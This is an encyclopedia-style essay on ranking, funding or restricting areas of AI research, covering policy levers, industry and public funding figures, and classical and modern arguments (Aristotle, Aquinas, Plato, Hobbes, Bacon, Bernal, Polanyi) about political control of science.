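# Ranking or restricting areas of AI research by their contribution to the public good

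## What does it mean to rank or restrict an area of AI research?

To rank or restrict areas of research is to judge them by what they contribute to the public good, and in some cases to favour or forbid them on that basis. The public good here means the good of a whole community, used as the standard for judging its activities. Governments do something similar in medicine, energy and weapons whenever they write a research budget. Artificial intelligence (AI) is an awkward case because private companies build nearly all of the most capable general-purpose systems, known as frontier AI, and some of the people who build them think that certain lines of work could do harm on a very large scale. Such concerns led most recently to calls in 2026 to limit research on AI that improves itself.

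Three questions are open. Can a public goal, such as human welfare or avoiding catastrophe, justify a society in ranking, favouring or forbidding lines of AI research? Who could decide what that goal is when citizens disagree? Could anyone enforce the resulting policy on companies and states that would rather continue their research? The answers are independent, so a society might have the right to stop a line of research but be unable to enforce a ban.

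### Ranking, prioritising and restricting

Ranking areas of research means ordering them by their expected contribution to a stated goal, whether or not anyone acts on the order. An area here means a topic on which an identifiable group of people already works and publishes. Suppose a panel of researchers publishes its judgment that interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a trained model) will do more to avert catastrophe than multi-agent learning (the training of several AI systems that interact). The panel has ranked the two areas, even if no budget changes. The higher-ranked area should not necessarily get the next dollar, because it may already have all the people it can use.

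Prioritising means giving some areas more money, computing power, posts or prestige than others without forbidding any. According to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026), the White House has promised $5 billion for AI in science and will take it from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies. Overall federal research funding is set to fall in 2027. Research in other fields remains lawful, but the researchers will probably compete for less money.

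To restrict an area of research is to limit by rule who may do it, how they may do it, or whether they may publish the results, or to prohibit it entirely. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, has argued for something close to prohibition. He told an Australian forum that facial recognition was so dangerous that "we shouldn't be working on it at all", with a possible exception for limited uses such as access for disabled people. The Australian Human Rights Commission, which he had advised, instead recommended a moratorium on some high-risk uses in a May 2021 report, as Research Professional News reported in *Some AI research should be halted, top academic says*. Unlike a ban on research, a moratorium on uses leaves laboratories free to improve the technique.

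Banning research needs a stronger justification than declining to fund it, because a scientist who is refused a grant can still legally do the work with other funding. The difference is smaller in frontier AI. Researchers cannot pay out of their own savings for an experiment that needs thousands of specialised chips, so refusing to supply the chips stops the experiment in practice.

### Where research ends and a product begins

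In most engineering, research produces a finding, development turns it into a working product, and deployment puts the product to use. Engineers can test a wing in a wind tunnel, for example, without putting passengers on it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes the life of an AI system in two phases. During development, engineers design a model, train it on large amounts of data and then enhance it, for instance by further training on human feedback. During deployment, people run the model, often in many copies at once. This scheme has no separate phase for research, and it would be hard to add one.

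AI research is hard to separate from building usable systems because researchers have to train a model to find out whether a new training method works. A small model will have little practical use, but a large one may be a usable system that the company can release, keep for its own work or discard. The two activities are also hard to separate in company accounts. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, could not establish how OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, separates research from training in its 2024 spending on computing power, so it recorded them as a single sum of $5 billion.

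Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share of this spending that goes to the final training runs of released models. It was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese companies whose stock-market filings made the calculation possible. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, and models that were never released. The sample is only three companies, and the figures measure money rather than computation. Chips are idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so experiments may account for a smaller share of computation than of spending. Still, a rule that covered only the training of released models would miss most of what these companies spend on research computing. A rule against large experiments would restrict work on future products as well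 as scientific research.

### The areas in question

Capability research aims to make AI systems able to do more, or to do the same things more cheaply. Safety research aims to make them less likely to cause harm. Its branches include alignment, interpretability and evaluation. Alignment researchers try to make a system pursue what people intend rather than something similar that its training happened to reward. Interpretability researchers study how a trained model's internal calculations produce its answers. Evaluation researchers give a model tasks to measure what it can do, what it tends to do and where it fails.

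Fairness researchers study whether a system treats some groups unjustly, for instance by rejecting one group's loan applications more often without good reason. Facial recognition uses an image of a face to identify a person or check a claimed identity. A newer area is AI that does AI research, in which systems write the code, run the experiments and propose the ideas used to build their successors. If each generation developed a more capable one, the process would be recursive self-improvement (RSI).

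These labels overlap because a safety researcher can use a test of how well a model writes software to identify risks, while a capability researcher can use the same test as a target. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), which lists the topics the US government funds, includes both purposes. It places interpretability under the security of AI systems and also commits agencies to building benchmarks that will spur AI development.

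The usual statistics divide AI research differently. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, sorts papers into ten topics that include machine learning, computer vision and robotics but not alignment, interpretability or fairness. The federal supplement breaks down funding by agency and broad programme. Neither source reports how much anyone spends on interpretability, which is a handicap for a government that wants to spend more on it.

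### The levers and who holds them

Anyone who wants to favour an area or hold it back has six main means.

| Lever | Effect on an area | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | Money for some topics and not for others | Legislatures fix the totals; agencies and private foundations pick the projects |
| Computing power | Cheap access to chips, costly access or none | AI companies and cloud providers; governments, through subsidies and export controls |
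| Hiring | Posts, salaries and prestige | Companies and universities |
| Publication rules | Delay, partial release or secrecy | Journals, conferences and employers; governments, for classified work |
| Licences | Work only with permission and on set conditions | Regulators, under powers from a legislature |
| Prohibition | No lawful work at all | Legislatures, and states jointly by treaty |

Several parties can share control over research funding. In the United States, the President proposes a research budget and Congress decides. Congress set the fiscal year 2026 budgets for the main science agencies in two acts, which the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* lists. Scientific American reports a plan to have political appointees choose among individual proposals in place of peer reviewers, who are other scientists in the field. Thousands of scientists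 have condemned the change. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, defends it by arguing that fewer grants now pursue groundbreaking ideas.

Controlling access to computing power is a newer way to steer research, and in some ways a firmer one. Sastry and colleagues point out that large clusters of chips are easier to control than data, algorithms and trained models, which are easy to copy. A cluster is hard to hide and easy to measure, its owner can shut people out, and a handful of firms dominate key steps in making the chips. A government could therefore subsidise access for safety researchers, or refuse access to a project it thought reckless. Sastry and colleagues also warn that careless controls could threaten privacy and concentrate power, and that small specialised systems would escape them because they need few chips.

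Computer scientists already disagreed about publication rules in 2018, as Axios reported in *Computer science's public safety question*. Brent Hecht of Northwestern University wanted researchers to publish potentially harmful findings together with a discussion of what might limit the damage. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, thought that in rare cases researchers should not publish such findings at all. Scharre's reasons for withholding a harmful finding included that it was difficult to discover but easy to reproduce. Computer security follows a practice between these two positions, in which the person who finds a flaw generally tells the software's makers first and the public after the makers have had time to repair it.

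A company with its own money, chips and staff can ignore most of these measures unless they are legally binding. The influence of public budgets on AI research therefore depends on how much of the research such companies do.

### Who does the research, and who pays

Companies do nearly all frontier AI research, measured by finished models. Stanford HAI's list of notable models, which is hand-picked rather than exhaustive, includes 95 from 2025. Industry made 87 of them and universities made one. Companies also own most AI supercomputers. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that industry's share of the computing power in these machines rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, when the public sector had less than 20%. Their data cover only 10–20% of the world's capacity, though they believe the distribution is broadly representative. Chip ownership is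 also only a loose guide to who does frontier research, since Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power probably goes to other uses.

The gap in money is wide too. OpenAI alone spent about $19 billion on research and development in 2025, according to audited figures that the Financial Times obtained and Tanna (2026) relayed in *OpenAI spending hit $34 billion last year ahead of planned IPO*. That is about half of the $37.0 billion that all American companies together spent on AI research and development in 2022, including $33.4 billion of their own money, according to estimates in *Companies with domestic R&D paid for by the company and others* from NCSES, the federal statistical office for science. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has since committed about $50 billion to computing power for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

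By comparison, the National Science and Technology Council estimates federal AI research and development at about $4.2 billion for fiscal year 2025, made up of $2.4 billion designated as AI and $1.8 billion for AI work inside other programmes. The President's request for 2026, which is not the amount Congress enacted, was $2.8 billion. The federal total also includes AI work at the agencies for farming, health and weather, so the public share of frontier research must be smaller than a comparison of totals suggests.

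Figures for private investment leave out China's state funding of AI companies. Private investment in AI is $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, but Quartz, in its summary of the Stanford report, adds that Chinese government guidance funds have put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms since 2000. All these figures measure investment in companies, and only some of that money pays for research.

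Academia still produced 68.1% of the AI publications in 2024 whose authors' affiliations were known, compared with 12.4% from government institutions and 11.5% from industry, according to Stanford HAI. A ministry with a grant budget can therefore change much of what the field publishes while barely affecting the work that produces the most capable systems.

### Public goods and harms to outsiders

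The public good is what a community aims at when it asks whether an activity is worth having. Economists use the term "a public good" more narrowly, for something that one person can use without leaving less for others and that is hard to withhold from people who have not paid, such as street lighting. A public good in this sense may not serve the public good, since a published recipe for breaking into hospital computers has both properties but would hardly benefit the community.

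Basic research seeks knowledge without an immediate use in mind. Once published, its findings are a public good in the economist's sense, so markets supply too little of this research. If a project would cost a company $10 million, earn it $6 million and be worth $20 million to everyone else, society would gain $16 million overall. But the company would lose $4 million, so it does not fund the project. In general, a firm weighs its own benefit *b* against its cost *c* and ignores the benefit *s* to others, so worthwhile research goes undone whenever *b* < *c* < *b* + *s*.

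Frontier AI fits this account only in part. American companies' share of basic research funding, across all fields, rose from 21% in 2012 to an estimated 35% in 2023, while the federal share fell from 52% to 41%, according to figures quoted by the Association of American Universities (AAU). (Basic research made up 15% of all research and development performed in the country in 2023, according to NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*.) But companies do most of their research in-house, where they can keep the results. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025.

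A firm can protect the profit from its research by keeping the results secret, but this stops others from learning from them, and secrets can leak. Denain and Wu cite a disclosure by the AI company Anthropic that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's model Claude to train its own systems. A rival that learns what works at the frontier can skip many of the failed experiments that somebody else paid for. The shortfall in funding is probably worst in safety research. A reliable way to tell whether a model is deceiving its users would protect every company's customers and many bystanders, but few of them would pay the discoverer. Companies still have some reason to fund such work, since untrustworthy products sell badly.

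A project can also cause external harm, which falls on people who had no part in the decision. If *h* stands for that harm, the project is worth *b* + *s* − *c* − *h* to society, while the firm still considers only *b* − *c*. A large *s* is a reason to subsidize research and a large *h* is a reason to restrict it, but many areas of AI have both, and nobody can measure either very precisely before doing the work. Courts can make the firm bear part of *h* by awarding damages, but this fails when the loss exceeds everything the firm owns or when the victims cannot show who caused it.

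Ethics committees are another partial remedy, but Walsh had doubts about them, according to Research Professional News. He said they consider only research with clear impacts on humans, and so miss work that may later be put to another use. For example, the people a facial recognition system will one day scan take no part in the experiments that improve it. He was more worried about private companies than universities, and cited driverless car tests that went ahead without peer-reviewed data on their effects.

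## Why did classical philosophers place the sciences under political rule?

A government that funds or forbids research claims the right to judge it by a goal that the researchers may not share. Aristotle made the best-known classical argument for this right in the fourth century BC. *The Nicomachean Ethics* calls politics the master art and gives it authority over what a city studies. His teacher Plato had already wanted the city to supervise mathematics. In the seventeenth century, the English philosophers Francis Bacon and Thomas Hobbes disagreed about who should judge research.

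Several of the Greek terms are wider or narrower than their English equivalents. An art is any skill that rests on reasoning, such as medicine or shipbuilding, and its end is its purpose. Science in the strict sense is knowledge of things that could not be otherwise, as in geometry. Politics means the knowledge a good lawgiver would have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Political Theory* explains that Aristotle counted politics as a practical science, which aims at good action, as distinct from productive sciences, which make things, and contemplative ones, which seek truth for its own sake.

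### The master art

The argument takes up the first two chapters of the *Ethics* and goes roughly as follows, with the standard references to the Greek text in brackets.

1. Every art, inquiry and action aims at some good, which is its end (1094a1–3).
2. Some arts serve others. A bridle-maker works for riders, and cavalry riders work for a general (1094a10–14).
3. People pursue the end of the lower art for the sake of the higher one, so the higher end is more worth having (1094a14–16). Those who practise the higher art therefore direct those who practise the lower.
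4. There is one end that people want for itself, and for the sake of which they want everything else. It is the highest good, and it belongs to the art with the most authority (1094a18–27).
5. Politics is that art (1094a27–b7).
6. So the lawgiver settles which sciences the city studies, which citizens learn them, and how far they go (1094a28–b2).

The bridle example is persuasive because nobody would want bridles if nobody rode, so a bridle-maker has no good answer when a rider says the bit is too heavy. If every activity in a city served the good life as bridle-making serves riding, a lawgiver who understood the good life could correct any of them in the same way. But all the clear examples are crafts, and it is much less obvious that geometry exists for the sake of the city.

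The steps listed above are also in a tidier order than in the original. In Ross's translation, Aristotle says that politics appears to be the master art, "for it is this that ordains which of the sciences should be studied". He uses control over the sciences as evidence that politics has the highest authority, whereas in the list that control is the conclusion. He seems to be describing what lawgivers already did, which doesn't show that they were right to do it. To justify the practice, a reader has to start from the premise that whoever is responsible for the good of the whole city must be able to direct the activities that affect it.

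That responsibility comes with a condition. In *Politics* III.6, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, constitutions are just when they aim at the common advantage and deviant when they aim only at the advantage of the rulers. A ruler who closes a line of research because it embarrasses him could not appeal to the master-art argument. (The citizens who shared in ruling were a minority of the city's inhabitants, since Greek cities excluded women, slaves and foreigners, so even a just constitution left most people out of the decision.)

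### Does every activity aim at the same good?

Premise 1 says that each activity aims at some good, and premise 4 says that there is one good for the sake of which people pursue everything. The second claim does not follow from the first. If P(*x*, *y*) means that people pursue *x* because of *y*, then

∀*x* ∃*y* P(*x*, *y*) does not entail ∃*y* ∀*x* P(*x*, *y*).

All roads end somewhere, but they need not all end in the same place.

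Whether Aristotle made this mistake depends on how we read one sentence (1094a18–22), which has the form "if A and B, then D". A is the supposition that there is an end we want for itself and for which we want everything else. B is the supposition that we do not choose everything for the sake of something further, since then the series would never stop and desire would be empty. D is the conclusion that this end is the best good. *Aristotle on the Best Good* (Vranas 2005) surveys the dispute. Peter Geach, Elizabeth Anscombe and J. L. Ackrill accused Aristotle of using B to prove A, which would be the fallacy of the roads. W. F. R. Hardie, Terence Irwin, Richard Kraut and Bernard Williams replied that he may only be supposing A to see what follows. Ackrill answered that if B does not support A, Aristotle had no reason to include it.

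Vranas develops a reply that Michael Wedin first made in 1981. On this reading Aristotle needs both A and B, because A alone would allow two supreme ends, each pursued for the sake of the other. Suppose people pursue everything for the sake of an end *a*. By B, there is an end that they pursue for nothing beyond it. That end must be *a*, because they pursue every other end for the sake of *a*. There cannot be a second end for which people pursue everything, since they would then pursue *a* for the sake of that end. So *a* is unique, and "the best good" is a fair name for it.

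A smaller gap remains in Aristotle's argument. He thinks that if people chose everything for the sake of something else, the series would go on without limit, but it could instead go in a circle. Somebody might work to eat, eat to stay strong, and stay strong to work. Vranas considers ways to rule out circles and finds that the most natural one, which adds assumptions about how ends can depend on each other, makes B superfluous again. He concludes that Aristotle did commit a fallacy here, though a subtle and excusable one.

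A later conference paper, *The Alleged Fallacy in Nicomachean Ethics I.2*, defends Aristotle differently. It claims that he had in mind a branching tree of some, not necessarily all, activities, with one highest end at the top. There may be other trees with other highest ends. This fits I.7 (1097a22–24), where Aristotle allows that there may be more than one end.

The rescue by Vranas and Wedin supports political control of research less than it may seem to. It makes the inference valid but leaves A as an assumption, which rests mostly on the claim that all the arts lead up to politics. If the sciences form a separate tree with truth at the top, this argument gives the lawgiver no authority over them, and political control of research needs another reason. One such reason is that researchers spend common resources and can injure other people, and a city may regulate both even if its citizens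 pursue a hundred unrelated goods. That reason would cover an expensive or dangerous experiment but not a geometer who works at home at her own expense.

The scholarly dispute gives Aristotle some help against the common objection that political direction treats research as a mere tool. He held that people choose honour, pleasure and understanding for their own sake and also for the sake of happiness (1097b2–5). Vranas borrows the example of a cellist who plays for its own sake and also to contribute to a quartet. Likewise, a mathematician can love the subject for itself while the city supports it for other reasons, and the two motives conflict only when they would lead to different work.

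Even if there is a single highest good, the lawgiver would know it only approximately. In Nicomachean Ethics I.3, Aristotle says that opinions about fine and just actions vary so much that people think such actions are fine or just only by convention, and he aims only to indicate the truth "roughly and in outline". A ranking of sciences by their contribution to the good life can hardly be more precise than the account of the good life it relies on, and modern citizens disagree about that account more openly than he expected.

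### Orders for the sake of wisdom

Aristotle himself set a limit to political authority at the end of Book VI, where he raised a puzzle about two kinds of wisdom. Practical wisdom is the ability to deliberate well about human goods, and he regards political wisdom as the same state of mind applied to a city. Philosophic wisdom is knowledge of the highest things. He says it would be strange if practical wisdom, the inferior of the two, had authority over philosophic wisdom. Yet lawgivers plainly do give orders about study.

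Aristotle says of theoretical wisdom that practical wisdom "issues orders, then, for its sake, but not to it" (1145a6–11). He compares this to medicine, in which a doctor tells a patient what to eat to become healthy but gives no instructions to health. In the same way, a lawgiver can provide teachers and leisure so that some citizens will become wise, without telling them what wisdom is. Concluding from such orders that politics is supreme would be like concluding that it rules the gods because the city also makes laws about religion.

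Aristotle gives the reason for the limit in VI.7. Politics cannot be the best kind of knowledge, because "man is not the best thing in the world", and the heavenly bodies are more divine. He mentions Thales and Anaxagoras, whom people thought wise but unpractical because they knew things that were "remarkable, admirable, difficult, and divine, but useless". He means this as praise, since some knowledge has a worth that cannot be measured by its advantage to humans.

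It is unclear how much this limit forbids. It could mean that the city may only help philosophers and never hinder them. Swanson (1992) leans toward this reading in *The Public and the Private in Aristotle's Political Philosophy*. She argues that Aristotle wanted the city to provide opportunities and resources for private activities that cultivate virtue, including philosophy, and she distinguishes facilitating such activities from interfering in them. But in I.2 the lawgiver still decides "up to what point" citizens should study, which seems to include the power to stop them. The two passages are compatible if the lawgiver may limit study for the sake of other human goods, such as defence or raising children, but has no authority to correct what the philosophers find.

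Very little AI research could qualify for this protection anyway. For Aristotle, philosophic wisdom concerns the highest things and scientific knowledge concerns what is eternal and could not be otherwise, and a language model is neither. A modern reader who wants to protect all pure research has to drop Aristotle's ranking of the objects of knowledge and argue that understanding is valuable whatever it is about.

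### The triangle and the knife

The theologian Thomas Aquinas makes a more useful distinction in his commentary on the *Ethics*, written around 1271. He separates a ruler's power to direct whether people practise a discipline from the power to direct what they do when they practise it (Book I, lecture 2, sections 26–27). A ruler can order a smith to work and to make a particular kind of knife. He can also order some people to teach geometry and others to learn it, because teaching and learning are voluntary acts that can serve the good of human life. But he cannot tell them what to conclude about a triangle, which "is not subject to the human will".

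AI research that builds models looks like the smith's work. For Aristotle, an art deals with things that may or may not come into being and that originate in their maker (VI.4), and a trained model fits that description well. A government that told a company to build its models with certain safeguards, or to keep them below a certain size, would be doing what Aquinas's ruler does when he specifies the knife. A mathematical proof that no learning algorithm can solve some class of problems is more like a geometer's conclusion about the triangle.

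Most of the field lies between these, because researchers often have to build a system to find something out. The distinction therefore works better for the steps of a project than for whole areas. Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a new training method makes models more truthful. A ruler could direct whether it runs the experiment, how large a model it trains and what data it uses, but could not decide whether the method works. The same holds for interpretability and evaluation. They study something people made, but once it exists, the facts about it no more depend on a minister's wishes than the angles of a triangle do. If a regulator ordered an evaluator to find a model safe, the order would not change whether the model was safe.

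Aquinas's argument protects researchers' conclusions but not their inquiry, because a ruler could abolish the teaching of geometry without dictating anything about triangles. Publishing a result is also a voluntary act, so by the same reasoning a ruler could forbid it. One of Aquinas's reasons for leaving geometers alone is that their conclusions cannot be directed to human life. That reason applies poorly to AI research. A finding about how to make a model better at breaking into computers is true whatever anyone wants, but it bears directly on human life.

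In section 31, Aquinas also limits the supremacy of politics to the practical sciences, which deal with human affairs. He places theology, which studies the end of the whole universe, above every other science. In a society without an agreed theology, no science holds that position, and a reader may either leave politics at the top or deny that any science must rank highest.

### Plato on researchers who will not obey

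Aquinas assumes that a geometer will teach if the ruler orders it. Plato is less confident of such obedience in the *Republic*. Socrates and his companion Glaucon are planning the education of an ideal city's future rulers, and Socrates remarks that solid geometry, the study of three-dimensional figures, has fallen behind for two reasons (528b–c). The subject is hard and no city honours it, so people pursue it half-heartedly. Researchers also need a director, who is difficult to find, and as things stand they would be "too arrogant" to follow one.

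Socrates thinks the whole city could deal with both problems by supervising the subject and honouring it. The specialists would then accept advice, and steady work would bring out the truth. This is a proposal to prioritise an area of research, and Paul Shorey, who translated the passage, describes the result in his notes as endowed research. Plato assumes that researchers will take direction only from people who respect and support their work.

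In *Plato on Why Mathematics is Good for the Soul*, Burnyeat (2000) argues that for Plato the content of mathematics is itself part of understanding goodness, and that this understanding qualifies people to rule. The future rulers study mathematics for ten years from the age of twenty, far longer than they could need for drawing up troops or laying out a camp, uses that Socrates calls by-products. The public good Plato has in mind therefore already includes knowledge, so the conflict between usefulness and truth that troubles a modern research council hardly arises in his city.

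The evidence that direction would have helped is weak. Socrates himself says that solid geometry is advancing despite every obstacle because of its charm, and Izumi, in *The Role of Stereometry in Plato's Republic*, lists its "marvellous growth" among the things Socrates praises. Burnyeat credits its creation mainly to the mathematician Theaetetus, well after the date at which Plato sets the conversation. In an old story, Plato was himself the missing director and set problems for the mathematicians of his school, the Academy. Zhmud, in *Plato as "Architect of Science"*, finds no reliable evidence that Eudoxus and the other mathematicians in the story were ever Plato's pupils or close associates. He traces the story to the early Academy and to interpretations of the dialogues. The passage in the *Republic* is best read as a conjecture about how to organise research, without evidence that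 the approach had succeeded.

Plato's approach also transfers poorly to frontier AI. His city influences specialists by offering them something they lack. The leading AI companies already have money and prestige, so a government that offered them a little more would have little reason to expect them to obey.

Plato gives a more general argument for political control in a later dialogue, the *Statesman* (303e–305e). A visitor from Elea gets a young man to agree that people can learn skills such as music and handicrafts, and that judging whether they ought to learn them belongs to a different science. The young man says that this science should control the others, or be their "overseer and governor" in Jowett's translation. The visitor then applies the point to public life. An orator knows how to persuade, but someone else must decide whether the occasion calls for persuasion or force. A general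 knows how to fight a war, but the statesman decides whether to have one. The true king decides when these experts should begin their work, but does not do it himself.

The argument is attractive because skill at doing something does not include knowing when to do it. An engineer who can train a very capable model has no special knowledge of whether society is ready for one. But the young man agrees in a single line that judging entails controlling, when he could have asked for more argument. The visitor also has to explain how a ruler can judge whether to use a skill he does not understand. A general who misjudges what his army can do will mislead even a wise king about whether to fight, and AI researchers have often been wrong about what their next system could do.

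Earlier in the same dialogue (299b–e), as an example of political control gone wrong, the visitor imagines a city that has fixed the rules of medicine and navigation in law and punishes anyone who investigates them further. The young man replies that the arts would perish and could never recover, because the law would forbid inquiry into them, and that life, already hard, would become unbearable. So Plato defends rule by someone who understands when research is worth doing, but he attacks a standing ban that nobody with that understanding can revise. He says little about what a city should do without such a person.

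### Hobbes on doctrines that threaten peace

Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, after a civil war that he blamed partly on what preachers and universities had taught. In chapter 11 he denies that there is any such thing as the "greatest good" of the old moral philosophers, because desire moves from one object to the next for as long as a person lives. In its place he puts peace, which people need whatever else they want. He can therefore accept that people want different things and argue only that none of them will get far in pursuing those things during a war.

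In chapter 18 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes gives the sovereign, the person or assembly with supreme power, the right to judge which doctrines favour peace and which endanger it. The sovereign also decides who may address crowds and who will examine books before publication. Hobbes reasons that people act on their opinions, so a ruler who cannot govern their opinions cannot govern their actions. He adds that only truth should matter in a doctrine, but that a doctrine contrary to peace could not be true. This would let the sovereign dismiss as false any doctrine judged dangerous to peace. The claim is plausible, if at all, only for doctrines about what people ought to do, and it certainly does not hold for physics.

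Hobbes is more careful in chapter 46, where he complains that church authorities had punished people merely for discussing the motion of the earth. If such opinions are true, he says, they cannot contradict true religion, and competent judges should examine them first. But if they tend to cause disorder, the civil power may silence them, and it may lawfully punish those who "teach even true philosophy" against the law. A doctrine's truth therefore does not settle whether it may be taught. Hobbes's sovereign can stop a geometer from teaching his conclusions, so he does not need to dictate them, which Aquinas's ruler could not do.

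Hobbes knew that rulers might abuse such a power. He remarks in chapter 11 that if a theorem about the angles of a triangle had threatened someone's hold on power, that person would have burned all the geometry books he could reach. But Hobbes offers no protection against a sovereign who does this, because he thinks any body able to overrule the sovereign would bring back the danger of civil war. Swanson objects on Aristotle's behalf that Hobbes lets the sovereign forbid even virtuous conduct and print whatever he thinks security requires on the "clean paper" of common people's minds.

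Of the classical ends, Hobbes's is the closest to avoiding catastrophe, because people with nothing else in common have reason to want both. But Hobbes feared seditious books, which do harm only if readers believe them, so a ruler can answer them with better books. A dangerous AI system could do harm without persuading anybody, and argument would not prevent that. This makes controlling research easier to defend than controlling opinion, if the danger is real. It also means that a government cannot reuse Hobbes's case for censorship unchanged and must show how the research itself would cause the harm.

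### Bacon's researchers keep their own secrets

Bacon, a former Lord Chancellor of England, left an unfinished story, *New Atlantis*, which appeared in 1627, the year after his death. In it, European sailors reach an unknown island, Bensalem, whose most admired institution is a research college named Salomon's House. A king founded the college long ago to discover the causes of things and to enlarge human power "to the effecting of all things possible".

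The college has thirty-six fellows with fixed duties. Twelve sail abroad under false nationalities and bring back books and reports of experiments. Others collect experiments from books, try new ones, arrange the results in tables or look for practical uses. After the whole college meets to discuss the work so far, three fellows design new, more searching experiments. These three direct the research, a role Plato also wanted filled, but they are researchers themselves.

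The fellows also decide together which discoveries to publish, and they swear an oath to conceal the rest. The Father who describes the college says of these, "some of those we do reveal sometimes to the state and some not." This reverses Hobbes's arrangement, in which the sovereign decides what authors may publish. Bacon agrees with Hobbes that some knowledge should not circulate, but he seems to think it may need to be kept from the government too, perhaps because the college makes weapons, among many other things.

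The case for Bacon's arrangement is that the discoverers understand a discovery first and best. A ruler who insisted on seeing every discovery in order to judge it would already possess the dangerous ones. The weakness is that nobody checks the fellows. Bacon gives no example of a secret they kept, no rule by which they decide, and no procedure for a fellow who thinks the others are wrong. He makes them trustworthy by describing them as wise and pious and giving them no commercial motive. AI companies also decide for themselves which results to publish, but they have competitors and investors to consider. An outsider cannot easily tell whether a company is withholding a method because it is dangerous or because it is profitable.

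### What a modern reader would have to accept

All of these arguments assume that somebody can foresee, at least roughly, where a line of research will lead. The chemist Michael Polanyi later denied that any central authority could do this. The arguments' other assumptions differ, so a reader may accept one and reject the rest.

| Argument | What a modern reader must accept |
|---|---|
| Aristotle, *Ethics* I.1–2 | There is one highest good for a community. The sciences serve it, as bridle-making serves riding. Lawgivers know it well enough to give directions and aim at the common advantage. |
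| Aristotle, *Ethics* VI.13 | Some knowledge is worth more than any practical benefit. The research in question is of that kind. |
| Aquinas, commentary on *Ethics* I, lecture 2 | One can separate the choice to investigate from the conclusion. Rulers may direct any voluntary act for the sake of the common good. |
| Plato, *Republic* VII | Researchers do better work under a director. Public honour and support will make them accept one. |
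| Plato, *Statesman* | Knowing when to use a skill is a separate kind of knowledge. Some people have it, and having it entitles them to rule those with the skill. |
| Hobbes, *Leviathan* 18 and 46 | Peace matters more than the free teaching of truth. Research can endanger it. An unchecked sovereign is less dangerous than a divided one. |
| Bacon, *New Atlantis* | Some discoveries should remain secret, in certain cases even from the state. Researchers will judge which ones by the public good and not by their own advantage. |

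## What is the case for letting scientists choose their own problems?

The modern debate about who should choose research topics began in Britain in the late 1930s. J. D. Bernal, an Irish crystallographer and Marxist, wanted society to plan science around human needs. Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist at Manchester, thought planners could stop research but not steer it. Both had visited the Soviet Union and drew opposite lessons from it, and they also disagreed about whether anyone can know enough to direct other people's research.

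### Bernal's case for planning

Bernal (1938) argued in the essay *The Social Function of Science*, published a year before his book of the same name, that starvation, disease and war were no longer excusable. He saw no technical reason why people should still go hungry or do more than three or four hours of disagreeable work a day, and he blamed outdated political and economic systems for these evils. Research that could relieve them also lacked money, which he called "but one step removed from the starving of man".

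Bernal thought that if scientists pursued knowledge for its own sake and ignored their social role, other forces would use their work and eventually destroy free inquiry too. *Science or Society?* (Tyabji, 1999) explains this by funding, since research serves the ends of the people who pay for it, whatever the researcher intends. On this view, research without a public plan follows the plans of private funders, which the public has not voted on.

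Bernal's planning was milder than the word suggests. He expected science to supply "unpredictable radical changes" in technique, so he can't have hoped to schedule discoveries. He wrote that among scientists "not orders, but advice, determine action". A decade later, according to a review in The Spectator (1949), he held that research could be free and efficient only if it was planned centrally to some degree, but democratically.

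Bernal's argument shows that useful research lacked money more convincingly than it shows that central planners would choose the right research. A government could spend more on nutrition research without planning the rest of science. Bernal also thought that science could determine which human desires were real and which were "fantastic", so planners might correct the wishes of the citizens they were supposed to serve.

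### Polanyi's jigsaw

When Polanyi visited Moscow in 1935, Nikolai Bukharin, a leading Bolshevik theorist, told him that people distinguished pure from applied science only because of the inner conflicts of capitalism (Fehér, *Science and Liberalism*). Polanyi came home alarmed, and in 1940 he helped found the Society for Freedom in Science, a British group that opposed the planners. Its members had to assent to five propositions (Society for Freedom in Science, 1953). Polanyi gave his best-known statement of the case two decades later.

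Polanyi (1962) argues in *The Republic of Science* that scientists coordinate their work although nobody is in charge of it. Each of them reads what the others have published and chooses the next problem accordingly, which Polanyi calls mutual adjustment. His test for coordination is to isolate people from each other. Women shelling peas in separate rooms shell as many as they would in one room, but scientists cut off from each other would finish the problems they already had and run out of good new ones.

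He then imagines that somebody needs a giant jigsaw puzzle finished quickly and hires helpers. There are four ways to use them.

1. Give each helper a share of the pieces. This fails because few of the pieces in any one share fit together.
2. Give each helper a copy of the whole set. The team then does little better than its best member.
3. Let all the helpers work on one puzzle in sight of each other. Whenever someone fits a piece, the others look for the step it has made possible, and whoever sees it first takes it.
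4. Put one person in charge of every move. The helpers stop looking for themselves, so the team can do no more than the director could do alone.

Polanyi thinks science works best in the third way. Nobody knows what the finished picture looks like, so scientists can advance only step by step, and they advance fastest when the person most competent to take each step chooses it.

Fehér objects that Polanyi's jigsaw example shows central direction to be unnecessary, but not harmful. This seems partly wrong, because a director who approved every move would slow the helpers down. But few planners want that much control. A funder who says "start with the sky" still leaves the helpers free to find the pieces. And in Polanyi's story, somebody has already decided, "for some reason", that this puzzle matters and must be finished soon. The example therefore supports letting scientists choose how to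 solve a problem much more strongly than it supports letting them choose the problem.

### What a central authority does not know

Polanyi's more general reason for distrusting planners is that no scientist understands more than a tiny part of science. Each can judge their own field and the fields next to it. These areas overlap, so a chain of judgments connects astronomy to medicine, and scientists come to share standards that no single person could apply to all of science. A ministry replacing this network would have to rely on a few people who each knew only a fragment.

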